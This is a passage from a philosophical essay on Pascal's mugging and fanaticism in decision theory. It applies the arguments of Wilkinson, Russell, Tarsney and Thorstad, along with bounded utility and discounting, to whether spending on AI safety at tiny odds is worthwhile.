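Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge and nobody can stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but some takeovers would leave humanity alive, so his figures aren't directly comparable with estimates of extinction risk. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano changed his view partly because AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who spoke at the same event, thinks superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed and that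 nobody knows how to keep it under control.

Critics reply that percentages like these have no basis, because no track record shows whether a person who says 10% is a better judge than one who says 0.1%. Some add that equally speculative arguments support the opposite conclusion, for example that AI will bring about a utopia that people should reach as soon as possible.

They are right that there is no track record yet, and building one will take years. Even if the risk of takeover were 10% a year, there would be about a 35% chance of getting through ten years without one (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). Christiano's forecast of superintelligence will be easier to check, but he gives two-to-one odds against it happening within the year, so a year without it would be only weak evidence against him. The lack of data is a reason to be uncertain about any estimate of the risk, including a very low one.

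Christiano's figures also depend on what people do. He hopes the three-year risk is below 50% because he hopes governments will sharply slow AI development. If that slowdown cut the risk from 50% to 30%, all those governments acting together would have a 20% chance of making the difference. An individual's chance would be far smaller.

### How small is the chance of making a difference?

The figures below set some rough difference-making probabilities side by side. For the gift and the national programme, the baseline risk is 10%.

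| Action | Chance that it makes the difference |
|---|---|
| Giving Bostrom's mugger the wallet | 1 in 10 quadrillion |
| Giving $5,000 to AI safety | 1 in 50 billion |
| Wearing a seat belt on a ten-mile drive | 1 in 10 million |
| Voting, with 10 million voters | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| One AI safety researcher's career | 1 in 25 million to 1 in 17,000 |
| A $250 billion national programme | 1 in 1,000 |
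| One AI company's safety programme | about 1 in 4 |

The evidence is best for seat belts. American roads see roughly one death per 100 million vehicle miles, and belts cut the risk of dying by about half. The risk varies widely between drunk and sober drivers, and between motorways and country lanes. The chance that a belt saves the driver's life also depends on how many drives are counted together. Over 50 years of two drives a day, it rises to about 1 in 300.

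The range for voting comes from a rule of thumb that takes a number between 1 and 10, depending on how close the race is, and divides it by the number of voters. In a landslide, the chance that one vote decides the election is far lower. The mugger's odds are the ones a fictional Pascal gave when pressed.

The figures for the national programme and the gift both come from the biosecurity estimate that Thorstad discusses, in which $250 billion cuts the original risk by 1%. Nobody knows whether spending would reduce AI risk as effectively.

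For the researcher, the higher figure comes from an advocate's calculation made when the field was tiny. It multiplies a 10% chance of superintelligence within a century by a 30% chance that more and earlier work could solve the safety problem, then by the 1% of that second chance that a team of five might contribute. The result is 0.03% for the team, or 0.006% per person. All three inputs are guesses, and five people then added about 20% to the field's effort, a larger share than they would add now. The lower figure treats a career costing $10 million as a share of the national programme. The higher figure is about 1,500 times the lower one.

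The company's figure is the fall from 75% to 51% in Gan's baseline scenario, which rests on judgements about risk. It's hard to believe that one company could do 240 times as much as a national programme. The gap arises because the risk in Gan's scenario starts much higher and falls by about a third, while in the biosecurity estimate it falls by a hundredth.

Even with errors this large, a company or a government has a far better chance of making a difference than the mugger offers. A researcher's chance is probably comparable to that of a voter or a driver wearing a seat belt, and few people think that voting or wearing a seat belt is a case of Pascal's mugging. The small donor is the hardest case. A chance of 1 in 50 billion is thousands of times worse than a voter's, but it is 200,000 times better than the mugger's, and 50 million such gifts would pay for the whole programme.

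Another check is to remove the astronomical stakes. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the $5,000 gift saves 0.16 lives in expectation. The same money would save one life through bed nets, but V would need to be only about six times larger for the gift to match that. At the mugger's odds, a promise to save all 8 billion people would be worth less than a millionth of a life.

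## Why do some philosophers accept that tiny chances of enormous value should win?

A donor who gives $5,000 to AI safety for a 1 in 50 billion chance of making a difference may not be falling for a mugging, but the gift will almost certainly achieve nothing, and the same money would have bought bed nets. The usual defence is that the gift has the higher expected value, but that won't persuade anyone who already doubts premise 4. Several philosophers have therefore tried to defend long shots from weaker principles, which many critics of expected value also accept.

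### What fanaticism claims

Fanaticism is the view that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V large enough that getting V with probability ε, and nothing otherwise, is better than getting v for certain.

Fanatics hold that for any probability, however small, some prize is large enough to make the gamble worth taking. They can still turn down a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten people, as long as they accept that the same chance of saving some larger number would be worth taking.

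Anyone who maximises expected value and puts no limit on how good outcomes can be is a fanatic, because they will give up a certain value v for any chance ε of a larger value V, however small ε is, as long as V is greater than v/ε. More cautious people can be fanatics too. Suppose someone squares the probability of winning before multiplying it by the prize. They would give up saving one life for certain in exchange for a one-in-a-million chance of saving more than a trillion people, whereas an expected value maximiser would require a prize of just over a million. Beckstead and Thomas show that risk-weighted expected utility theory, which allows this kind of caution, still leads to fanaticism unless utility has an upper limit.

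Fanaticism also has a version for losses. Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, describes a woman with a cough who misses her mother's birthday party. The cough is probably an allergy, but she might give her grandfather COVID-19. Most people would accept a sure loss to avoid a small chance of a much worse one. Negative fanaticism extends this to any odds, holding that for any sure loss and any probability above zero, there is some larger loss that would be worse to risk at that probability. Spending to prevent extinction could fall under either version, depending on whether extinction counts as a loss or a missed gain.

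### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of ten years. He then keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by 10 and the chance of getting them by 0.999.

| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
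| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10^693 | about 50% |
| 13,800 | 10^13,800 | about 1 in a million |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 2 in 10^22 |

Each trade looks worth accepting, but someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. The same problem arises if the prizes are lives saved, or if the devil cuts the chance by less each time and makes more offers.

Every theory of such gambles has a counterintuitive implication. On *reckless* theories, which Beckstead and Thomas so name but most other writers call fanatical, the last ticket is not worse than the first. On *timid* theories, some trade in the chain is not an improvement, because no number of extra years from the devil makes up for a 0.1% cut in the chance of winning. Capping the value of outcomes is one way to be timid. On *non-transitive* theories, every trade is an improvement, but it doesn't follow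 that the whole chain is, because A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Few people in this debate want to give up transitivity. Suppose someone liked each new ticket better than the last, but liked the first better than the final one. They would pay a little for every trade, pay again to get the first ticket back, and then be willing to make the same trades again.

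It's hard to say where the timid option should stop accepting improvements, although it sounds more sensible. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of triggering a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to modify the machine so that, if triggered, it saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 people the other 1%. That seems like an excellent change. The next modification raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After a thousand modifications, the machine saves 10^1003 people with probability 9.9%, and otherwise nobody. Someone who thinks no prize can make up for a fall from 10% to 9.9% has to refuse one of the modifications, although each puts only one more life at risk. Beckstead and Thomas can construct a similar sequence for any timid theory.

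Fanaticism has its own problems. For a fanatic, there is a prize so large that a ½ chance of it is better than one life for certain, a second prize so large that a ¼ chance of it is better than the first prize for certain, and so on without end. A gamble with a ½ chance of the first prize, a ¼ chance of the second, and so on is then better than any prize it could pay out, so whatever the player won, they would rather give it back and play again. Fanaticism about finite goods also leads to Pascal's wager. If a slim chance of an extremely long happy life is better than a century of happy life for certain, then the same chance of an endless happy life must be better too.

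### Wilkinson's case for accepting the gamble

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, thinks that the reckless option, letting tiny chances of enormous value win, is the least bad. His main example is a choice between two uses for $2,000. The money could buy bed nets that would certainly save one life, or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a minute chance, perhaps 1 in 10^100, of letting infinitely many happy minds exist. Wilkinson's argument would also work with a large enough finite number of minds.

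Wilkinson admits that his intuition is to buy the bed nets, but he doesn't trust it, because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one experiment, people refused to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence that was wrong 1 time in 100 as on evidence that was wrong 1 time in a million. These findings are a reason to be cautious about the intuition, but they don't refute it. The people in the insurance experiment were wrong to treat 1% as zero, but it doesn't follow that treating 1 in 10^100 as zero is wrong.

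Wilkinson's first argument is a chain of small steps like the devil's. It relies on transitivity and a principle he calls Minimal Trade-Offs, according to which there is some small percentage cut in the chance of winning that a big enough increase in the prize can always make up for. He concedes that someone who finds fanaticism absurd could reject this principle. His other arguments are meant to show what else they would have to reject.

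### Multiplying all the stakes

The second argument uses Scale Independence, the principle that if one gamble is at least as good as another, it remains so when every value in both is multiplied by the same positive number.

Suppose a critic of fanaticism thinks that a one-in-a-million chance of saving lives, however many, is never better than saving 1,000 people for certain. If they also think that a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion people is better than saving one person for certain, they violate Scale Independence. Multiplying the number of lives in both options by 1,000 gives a one-in-a-million chance of saving a trillion people against saving 1,000 for certain, and the critic has already said that saving the 1,000 is at least as good.

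The critic could instead say that a one-in-a-million chance of a prize is never better than a sure good, even a minute of mild pleasure. But if the range between one in a million and certainty is divided into very fine steps, there must be two neighbouring probabilities where no prize at the lower one, however large, is better than any prize at the higher one, however small. Otherwise, small steps would lead back to fanaticism. The critic might have to hold, for example, that a 2% chance of saving a trillion people is no better than a 2.000001% chance of a minute's mild pleasure.

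Scale Independence would be a bad principle for money, because a poor person's first thousand dollars matter more than their next thousand. Wilkinson replies that the units here measure moral value, and that one more life adds the same amount however many others there are. This will convince people who already agree that each life adds equally to the total and should weigh equally in risky choices. Anyone who thinks extra lives should weigh less in risky choices when the numbers are already huge has a reason to reject Scale Independence, and the argument doesn't refute their view.

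### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

The Egyptology objection comes from population ethics. If the goodness of the world depended on the average happiness of everyone who ever lived, a couple deciding whether to have a child would need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Most philosophers find this absurd, since the couple can't change anything about ancient Egypt.

In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism face a version of the same objection. His simplest case adapts one from Beckstead and Thomas. Suppose, for example, that a timid person thinks a 50% chance of any number of lives is no better than a 50.1% chance of 1,000 lives. They must choose between a big rescue and a small one without knowing whether 1,000 extra people once lived happily in Egypt.

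| | 50% chance | 0.1% chance | 49.9% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra lives in ancient Egypt | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Lives saved by the big rescue | 1 trillion | 0 | 0 |
| Lives saved by the small rescue | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Total with the big rescue | 1 trillion + 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total with the small rescue | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The big rescue is obviously better, since it has 500 times the chance of saving a billion times as many people. But if the timid person looks at the totals, the big rescue offers a 50% chance of about a trillion lives, and the small rescue a 50.1% chance of 1,000. They have to say that the big rescue is no better, because of something that may have happened thousands of years ago.

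The case depends on the strange coincidence that the big rescue succeeds exactly when the extra Egyptians existed. Wilkinson's 2022 paper has a version without this coincidence. That version relies on *stochastic dominance*, a principle that nearly all decision theorists accept. Under this principle, one option is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some.

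Suppose we must choose between saving one life for certain and taking a one-in-a-million chance of saving a vast number, and we are very uncertain about the value of the distant past. Whatever target we set for the world's total value, saving the one life makes the difference only if the past falls short of the target by less than one life. This is very unlikely if the past could have had any of an enormous range of values. The long shot has a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference if the past falls short by anything up to the size of the prize. If the prize is big enough and the possible values of the past are spread widely enough, including some extreme ones, the long shot gives a better chance of reaching every target. A spread of about a million lives is enough if it has the right shape. Anyone who accepts stochastic dominance must then take the long shot, even if they would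 have saved the one life had they known exactly what happened in the past.

In the Indology objection, the uncertainty is about the Indus Valley civilisation, a Bronze Age society that historians know even less about than ancient Egypt, but years of research could settle how well its people lived. Suppose a critic of fanaticism thinks that known facts about the distant past shouldn't affect today's choices. They can already tell that, whatever the research finds, they will judge the long shot to be no better than the sure life. But until they do the research, stochastic dominance requires them to judge the long shot better. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

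Wilkinson cites an argument by the philosopher Christian Tarsney that real uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets has roughly the right shape for this to apply in practice, at least for many gambles with odds of one in a billion or better. If so, someone could reject fanaticism and still have to favour a researcher whose career has a 1 in 25 million chance of preventing extinction, provided enough was at stake. A $5,000 gift with a 1 in 50 billion chance has longer odds than one in a billion, but Tarsney thinks the argument probably works for much longer odds too.

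### Russell's reply

Russell shows that the general principles behind the Egyptology and Indology objections also cause trouble for fanatics.

The Egyptology objection rests on separability, the principle that adding the same distant events to two options never changes which is better. Let W be the St. Petersburg game, which has a ½ chance of creating 2 happy lives, a ¼ chance of creating 4, a ⅛ chance of creating 8, and so on. Two other lotteries, X and Y, depend on the same coin flips and one bonus coin. If the bonus coin lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many lives as W. If it lands tails, X and Y swap.

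X has a ½ chance of creating 1 life, a ¼ chance of 3, a ⅛ chance of 7, and so on. W offers one more life at each of these probabilities, so it is better than X, and better than Y for the same reason. By separability, getting W's result both here and in a distant galaxy should be better than getting X here and Y there. But one of X and Y always creates 1 life and the other creates one fewer than twice as many as W, so together they create exactly as many lives as the two copies of W. Separability therefore implies that an outcome can be better than another that is exactly as good.

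Separability therefore conflicts with stochastic dominance if the number of happy lives is all that matters. Someone could keep both by supposing that there is a limit to how much value a galaxy can contain, so that extra lives there can't make up for large losses elsewhere. But Russell proves that separability and stochastic dominance, with some modest further assumptions, then imply that fanaticism is false.

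The Indology objection relies on the principle that if A would be no better than B whatever someone learned, then A is no better than B now. Fanatics break this principle too. A fanatic might be offered either a ticket for the gamble described earlier, which is better than all its own prizes, or a ticket for a separate run of the same gamble with slightly better prizes. The second ticket is better. But once the fanatic finds out what the second ticket will pay, it is worth only that one prize, and whatever the prize is, the unplayed first ticket is worth more. Fanatics therefore have the same inconsistency that Wilkinson finds in their critics.

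All of these problems involve gambles with infinitely many possible results. If separability covers only simple gambles, which have finitely many possible results, it no longer conflicts with stochastic dominance but still leads to fanaticism. Russell also considers a weaker learning principle that covers only questions with finitely many answers. Combined with the assumption that known distant events don't matter, and some technical conditions, this principle leads to fanaticism about gains, losses, or both.

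A person could be fanatical only about losses. In one of Russell's models, each extra happy life counts half as much as the one before, so gains level off, but each extra miserable life counts twice as much as the one before. People with these preferences would refuse to gamble on a tiny chance of a vast happy future but might gamble on a tiny chance of preventing vast suffering.

Russell doubts that the restriction to simple gambles can be justified, because the reason for ignoring ancient Egypt doesn't depend on how many possible outcomes a gamble has. He thinks every consistent view in this area is strange, and he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true.

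In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson instead proposes requiring separability only when the distant events are statistically independent of the options, as events in ancient Egypt normally are. This excludes Russell's example, in which the near and distant lotteries depend on the same coins. Wilkinson's argument from an uncertain past still works, and as far as he can tell, no contradiction follows.

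This restriction is easier to justify than Russell's, but many people will find its implications too strong. Together with stochastic dominance, it implies nearly all of expected value theory, and so rules out even the cautious fanatic who squares probabilities. Readers who wanted a defence of long shots that didn't depend on expected value may reject the principle instead.

### Is it irrational to take the long shot?

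Someone can reject fanaticism without thinking that long shots are irrational. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, treats fanaticism as a claim about what rationality requires. Fanatics think people must prefer the long shot if the prize is big enough, while anti-fanatics think people must sometimes prefer the sure good, however big the prize. A third possibility is that rationality doesn't require either preference.

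Tarsney also argues that philosophers have concentrated on the wrong gambles. If the baseline risk of extinction is 10%, spending on AI safety might raise the chance of survival from 90% to 90.0001%. The difference is tiny, but both probabilities are high, so the funder isn't choosing between certain extinction and a one-in-a-million chance of survival.

A rule that gives less weight to long shots than expected value does can give more weight to a small cut in the risk of extinction. The cautious person who squares probabilities would give up one life for a one-in-a-million chance of saving others only if at least a trillion lives were at stake. But raising the chance of survival from 0.9 to 0.900001 raises its square by about 1.8 millionths, so they would give up one life for this cut in the risk of extinction if only about 560,000 lives were at stake. An expected value maximiser would require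 a million in both cases.

So anti-fanatics who want to resist large sacrifices for tiny cuts in extinction risk need a broader rule that covers small shifts in probability as well as small probabilities. Tarsney proves that any such rule leads to circular preferences. Suppose someone thinks that saving one extra life for certain is always better than moving a one-in-a-thousand chance from any outcome to a better one. They are about to save 1,001 people and receive a series of offers.

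| Trades accepted | Lives saved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,001 for certain |
| 1 | 1,002 (99.9% chance) or 1 (0.1%) |
| 2 | 1,003 (99.8%) or 2 (0.2%) |
| 999 | 2,000 (0.1%) or 999 (99.9%) |
| 1,000 | 1,000 for certain |

Each trade adds one life to both possible results but raises the probability of the lower one by one in a thousand. By their own rule, every trade is an improvement, yet after a thousand trades they save 1,000 people instead of 1,001.

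The proof assumes only that preferences don't go in circles, that a better outcome for certain beats a worse one for certain, and that any outcome could be improved. These assumptions are much weaker than the ones fanatics need, and the proof doesn't use expected value or separability. Tarsney grants that an anti-fanatic could accept circular preferences. If they ignore only probability shifts smaller than one in 10^15, completing the circle takes at least 10^15 trades, more than anyone will ever make.

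### What incomplete preferences allow

Tarsney advises people who dislike fanaticism to have *incomplete preferences*. Someone with incomplete preferences may prefer neither the long shot nor the sure good, without thinking the two equally good. They may choose either one.

Such a person can avoid the circle by treating each choice as a commitment. At the start of the series in the table, their only preference is for 1,001 sure lives over 1,000. Each trade they accept commits them to ranking what they get at least as high as what they gave up. After 999 trades, they therefore rank their position at least as high as 1,001 sure lives. The last trade would leave them with 1,000, so they turn it down.

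At the rates used earlier, a foundation with $10 million could buy bed nets that save 2,000 people or fund safety work that lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 25 million. If the future holds 10^16 lives, the safety grant has an expected value of 400 million lives. Fanaticism implies that the safety grant is better if the future is valuable enough, and an expected value maximiser who accepts the figure of 10^16 lives would conclude that it is. A foundation with incomplete preferences may fund either. Its trustees could put a fifth of the budget into long shots because they are comfortable with that amount, without showing that the future is small or that future people don't matter.

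If two safety grants cost the same and target the same risk, funders should still choose the one that lowers it more, because it gives a better chance of the same good. They should also consider all their grants together, since a series of choices that each seemed acceptable could leave them with a worse result than one they could have had for certain.

This view leaves the trustees free to choose, but it gives them no basis for judging whether a fifth is better than a tenth or a half. Tarsney's only reason for preferring it to fanaticism is that fanaticism is so counterintuitive. Russell calls an earlier version of Tarsney's position a half-hearted rejection of fanaticism, because on that view accepting the gamble is no worse than refusing it.

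### From a ranking to a sum

Even if Wilkinson is right, fanaticism doesn't determine how much to spend on AI safety. It implies that for any given odds, some future would be valuable enough to justify the gamble, but not that the actual future is that valuable. A fanatic who doubts Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives, or who counts only the people alive today, could still buy bed nets instead of making the $5,000 gift.

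A fanatic also needs to know the odds, which for a budget means how much additional spending would reduce the risk. Two fanatics who agreed on a V as large as Bostrom's could still want budgets that differ by a factor of about ten thousand if one believed in curve A and the other in curve B.

The dispute matters most to small donors, who have the smallest chance of making a difference. Supporters of a government programme with a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing extinction mainly need evidence that the chance is that high. They don't need a theory under which enormous value can outweigh any probability, however tiny.

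## Does bounding or discounting the value of the future remove the problem?

People who dislike long shots can dispute V rather than the probabilities. They might hold that value has an upper limit, that later benefits count for less, or that humanity will probably die out before it enjoys most of them. Each of these views reduces the stakes, but each also has a drawback.

### Why unlimited utility breaks the axioms

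The standard defence of expected utility starts from axioms, simple rules that reasonable preferences are supposed to follow. According to the independence axiom, anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer a 50% chance of A to a 50% chance of B. According to the continuity axiom, if A is better than B and B is better than C, then a small enough chance of A, with C otherwise, is worse than B.

The St Petersburg game creates 2^n happy lives if a coin first lands heads on flip n. If every life adds the same amount of utility, the game violates continuity, because even a one-in-a-billion chance to play has infinite expected utility, so no chance of playing is small enough to be worse than one sure life. Ord (2025) points out in *Evaluating the Infinite* that a 50% chance to play has the same infinite value as playing for certain, although anyone who likes the game should prefer the certainty.

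In the original eighteenth-century St. Petersburg game, the prizes were money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* calls it absurd that a rational person should pay millions for a game that returns $4 or less three times out of four. Daniel Bernoulli argued that extra dollars matter less to someone already rich. But *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (2019) credits Karl Menger with noticing in 1934 that only a limit on utility avoids the paradox. If utility has no limit, then for every n some prize is worth 2^n units of utility, however slowly utility rises with money, and a game with those prizes again has infinite expected utility. If no prize is worth more than M, the game can't be either, because an average can't exceed the largest number in it.

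Kenneth Arrow proved in 1970 that any utility function satisfying his axioms must have an upper and a lower limit. This is a good argument for a bound, but it depends on applying the axioms to gambles with infinitely many possible results. Someone who applies them only to finite gambles can keep unlimited utility.

### A limit worth a trillion lives

Let the utility of saving n lives be

u(n) = 1 − exp(−n/10^12),

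where exp(x) means e^x. For small numbers the curve is almost straight, and each life adds about 10^-12. Saving a trillion people gives a utility of 0.63 and saving ten trillion gives 0.99995. No number of lives takes it past 1.

| Option | Expected lives saved | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Save 1 person for sure | 1 | 10^-12 |
| A 10^-20 chance of saving 10^40 | 10^20 | 10^-20 |
| Save 1,000 people for sure | 1,000 | 10^-9 |
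| Cut the risk of losing 10^16 lives by one in a million | 10^10 | 10^-6 |

With the bound, saving one person is a hundred million times better than the 10^-20 chance. The cut in extinction risk is as good as saving about a million people for certain, so it is still better than saving 1,000. Without a bound, it would be as good as saving ten billion.

If the value of saving lives is capped at a trillion times the value of saving one, Bostrom's mugger can't get around the cap by promising more. At odds of 1 in 10 quadrillion that he keeps his promise, the best promise he could make is worth a ten-thousandth of a life, or 50 cents at $5,000 a life. Under the same cap, a St Petersburg game that pays out in lives saved is worth about as much as saving 40 people, even though the expected number of lives saved is infinite.

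A bound on value could mean that the ten-trillionth life adds less value than the first, which many people find unfair to whoever comes last. It could instead mean that every life has the same value but the chooser is so averse to risk that huge totals carry little extra weight in a gamble. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, rejects fanaticism but doubts that either version captures what is wrong with it.

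### What the bound costs

Someone who accepts this curve is almost indifferent between saving 10^14 people and saving 10^40, and values the improvement at less than a 1 in 10^31 chance of saving one person. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of a coin toss in which heads yields 10^10 happy years. If that is already close enough to the limit, a person should refuse to raise the prize to 10^80 years when doing so adds one second of misery to the result for tails.

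Barrett raises a similar problem with a choice between a charity that would certainly save 1,000 people and spending the same money on a 90% chance of creating 10^27 happy lives. A bounded view favours the charity if the world is already close enough to the limit. This is much less of a problem when the limit is high, because the charity wins only if saving 1,000 people closes nine-tenths of the gap between the world's present utility and the maximum. On the curve above, it closes a billionth of the gap. The sure option would have to save more than 2.3 trillion people to beat a 90% chance of saving arbitrarily many.

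Under the exponential curve, the number of other people who have lived good lives, such as ancient Egyptians, also doesn't affect how the options rank, provided that number is known. If it is N and u applies to the total, saving n more people adds exp(−N/10^12) × u(n), and the first factor is the same for every option. Most other bounded curves lack this property.

Even the exponential curve gives strange results when the size of the population is uncertain and affects which option does any good. In a variant of another of Barrett's cases, you almost certainly live in a world of 10^14 people, but there is a 10^-18 chance that you are the only person who exists. One option adds 10^60 happy lives if the world is big. The other adds a single life if you are alone. On the curve above, the second option is more than ten trillion times better, even though it will almost certainly add no lives,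 because the big world has so little room left to improve.

Defenders can avoid this by applying u to the lives an action saves, ignoring whoever else exists. But then the value of an action depends on how people group their actions. A thousand projects that each save ten billion people are worth almost ten times as much when judged separately as when judged as a single programme.

A bound on total welfare can also go against the interests of everyone affected. In the abstract of a talk at the Australian National University, the philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that such a view recommends some gambles that are better for nobody and worse for some people. Suppose ten trillion people could either each have 40 happy years for certain, or all have 100 years if a single coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. The coin gives each person an expected 50 years. But if 100 years count as one life,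 the sure option has a utility of 0.98 and the coin 0.5. Many people would agree with the bounded view in this case, because tails would leave nobody alive.

Losses are a bigger problem because the formula has a ceiling but no floor. As n falls below zero, utility drops faster and faster, without limit. A mugger's threat to kill 10^14 people would then justify almost any payment. So would preventing extinction, if extinction counts as a loss of 10^16 lives rather than a missed gain. The view therefore needs a floor. But with a floor of −1 and a curve of the same shape, someone would accept a 99% chance of losing 10^40 lives to avoid a certain loss of five trillion. Beckstead and Thomas find this kind of risk-seeking especially implausible, which seems right.

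### Where should the limit be?

Replacing the 10^12 in the formula with any number between about 10^9 and 10^20 would preserve both verdicts in the table above, but the choice within that range can change the verdict in other cases. For example, a $5,000 gift with a 1 in 50 billion chance of preventing extinction is worth 20 lives at 10^12, which beats bed nets, but only a fifth of a life at 10^10, which does not. *Tiny probabilities of great value* adds that a very high cap can still give verdicts that look fanatical.

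A defender can reply that the bound isn't arbitrary, because people's choices reveal it. If someone would never give up saving one life for certain in exchange for odds worse than one in a trillion, however large the prize, their bound is the value of a trillion lives. This is a fair reply, but the bound can't help a donor who is undecided about odds of 1 in 50 billion, because they have to settle cases like that before they know what their bound is.

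Defenders of bounded utility also argue that the alternatives are worse. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises an argument by Robert Aumann that, in effect, people without a bound must be fanatics. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* describes a casino that offers infinitely many bets to a gambler with unbounded utility. Each bet is favourable, but anyone who takes them all is sure to lose. Fanatics can also lose money because they prefer an unplayed St Petersburg ticket to any prize it could pay. In *Tiny probabilities of great value*, a fanatic pays $50 now to stop themselves from paying $100 later to swap their prize for a new ticket.

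Ord thinks these problems call for better arithmetic rather than a change in people's values. He gives infinite sums exact values in the hyperreal numbers, which include a version of the infinite number ω. The St Petersburg game is then worth log₂ ω, rounded down, and a 50% chance to play is worth half as much. (Replacing ω with a trillion gives about 40, the game's value under the bound.) His method still requires giving up continuity, or at least revising it to allow infinitesimal probabilities. It weakens the case for a bound that rests on infinite sums, but it doesn't change the value of finite gambles, so a fanatic who adopts it still pays the mugger.

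### Giving later lives less weight

Time discounting doesn't limit how good an outcome can be. It gives each benefit less weight the later it comes. At a rate of d per year, a benefit t years away counts for 1/(1 + d)^t of its full value. A steady stream of one unit a year, forever, is then worth

1/(1 + d) + 1/(1 + d)² + 1/(1 + d)³ + … = 1/d,

which is finite for any constant rate above zero.

| | 0.1% a year | 1% a year |
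|---|---|---|
| Weight of a life in 100 years | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| In 1,000 years | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| In 10,000 years | 0.00005 | 6 × 10^-44 |
| Value of one unit a year forever | 1,000 | 100 |

Discounting at 0.1% a year reduces the value of Bostrom's 10^16 future lives to that of 10^10 present lives, not much more than the number of people alive today. Discounting at 1% reduces it to that of 10^9 present lives.

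Discounting keeps the total value of the future finite only if the value of each year grows more slowly than the discount rate. If yearly value grows by 2% and the discount rate is 1%, each year adds more than the one before and the total is infinite. Discounting also barely reduces the value of benefits that would come soon, such as when a mugger promises to save 10^40 people tomorrow.

Economists discount money partly because people in the future will probably be richer, and partly because a promised benefit may never arrive. Pure time preference, which gives someone's welfare less weight simply because they live later, is more controversial. Ord notes that infinite sums are one of the standard reasons for it. One unit of welfare a year forever and two units a year forever both add up to infinity, even though the second is better every year. Discounting makes both totals finite, and the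 second is then larger. Another argument is that people may care more about their own generation and their children, much as they care more about their own families, and that without such a preference people today would have to make endless sacrifices for the future.

The main objection to pure time preference is that when suffering happens seems no more relevant to how bad it is than where it happens. At a discount rate of 1% a year, someone living a thousand years ago should have thought one death in their own time as bad as about 21,000 deaths today. One death today would outweigh 10^43 deaths in 10,000 years. Partiality towards one's children can't explain these ratios, because it doesn't distinguish between strangers born 5,000 and 10,000 years from now. Thorstad observes in *High risk, low reward* that many philosophers find pure time preference hard to justify. A rate of 0.1% discounts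 less over a few centuries, but the same objection applies over longer periods.

People who refuse to discount can still compare many infinite futures. Under the overtaking criterion, one stream is better than another if its running total is higher from some date onward, so two units a year is better than one. Ord's hyperreals also give these streams values, 2ω and ω. However, some rearrangements change a stream's value. Delaying the stream 1, 2, 3, … by one year gives 0, 1, 2, …, which is one unit worse in every year and therefore worth ω less. So infinite sums alone don't require discounting welfare, though the alternatives also have odd implications.

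### Risk in later centuries

People who give every life equal weight may still discount the future because it might not happen. Thorstad uses a simple model to show how much difference this makes. Let each century of human existence have value v, and let r be the risk of extinction in each century. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

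A 20% risk of existential catastrophe per century gives the future an expected value of four centuries, and a 0.1% risk gives it an expected value of 999 centuries. The 20% risk has about the same effect as discounting the future at 0.22% a year.

Now suppose someone removes this century's risk entirely and leaves later risks as they are. The future is then worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the rest, or v/r in total. Subtracting what it was worth before gives

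v/r − v(1 − r)/r = v.

Eliminating the risk for one century gains exactly one century's worth of value, v, whether the risk was 20% or 0.1%. When the risk is higher, safety work has more risk to remove but a shorter expected future to protect, and the two effects cancel out. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk gains f × v.

On this model, the $5,000 gift is worth 0.2 lives if a century holds a billion lives, as in Bostrom's scenario, and 1.6 lives if it holds eight billion. The comparison with bed nets is therefore close, and no longer depends on how likely extinction is.

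Thorstad tries several ways of making the future more valuable. Suppose the value of each century grows with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, and v is the value of the present century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5v if the risk in every century is 20%, but 49,950v if it is 0.2%. Growth therefore adds far more to the value of reducing risk when risk is low. If every century is instead worth the same v and the risk is 20%, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century is worth only five-ninths of v. The higher people think the risk of extinction is, the weaker their grounds for a huge V, unless they expect the risk to fall.

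### Will the danger pass?

The time of perils hypothesis changes these results. The table gives Thorstad's figures for cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming the risk is 20% in each perilous century and lower afterwards.

| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 10 perilous centuries | 50 perilous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
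| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The hypothesis can restore an enormous V, but only if the danger is brief and followed by great safety. Surviving this century does little good if 49 equally dangerous centuries follow. The expected future approaches Bostrom's ten million centuries only if the later risk falls to about one in ten million per century.

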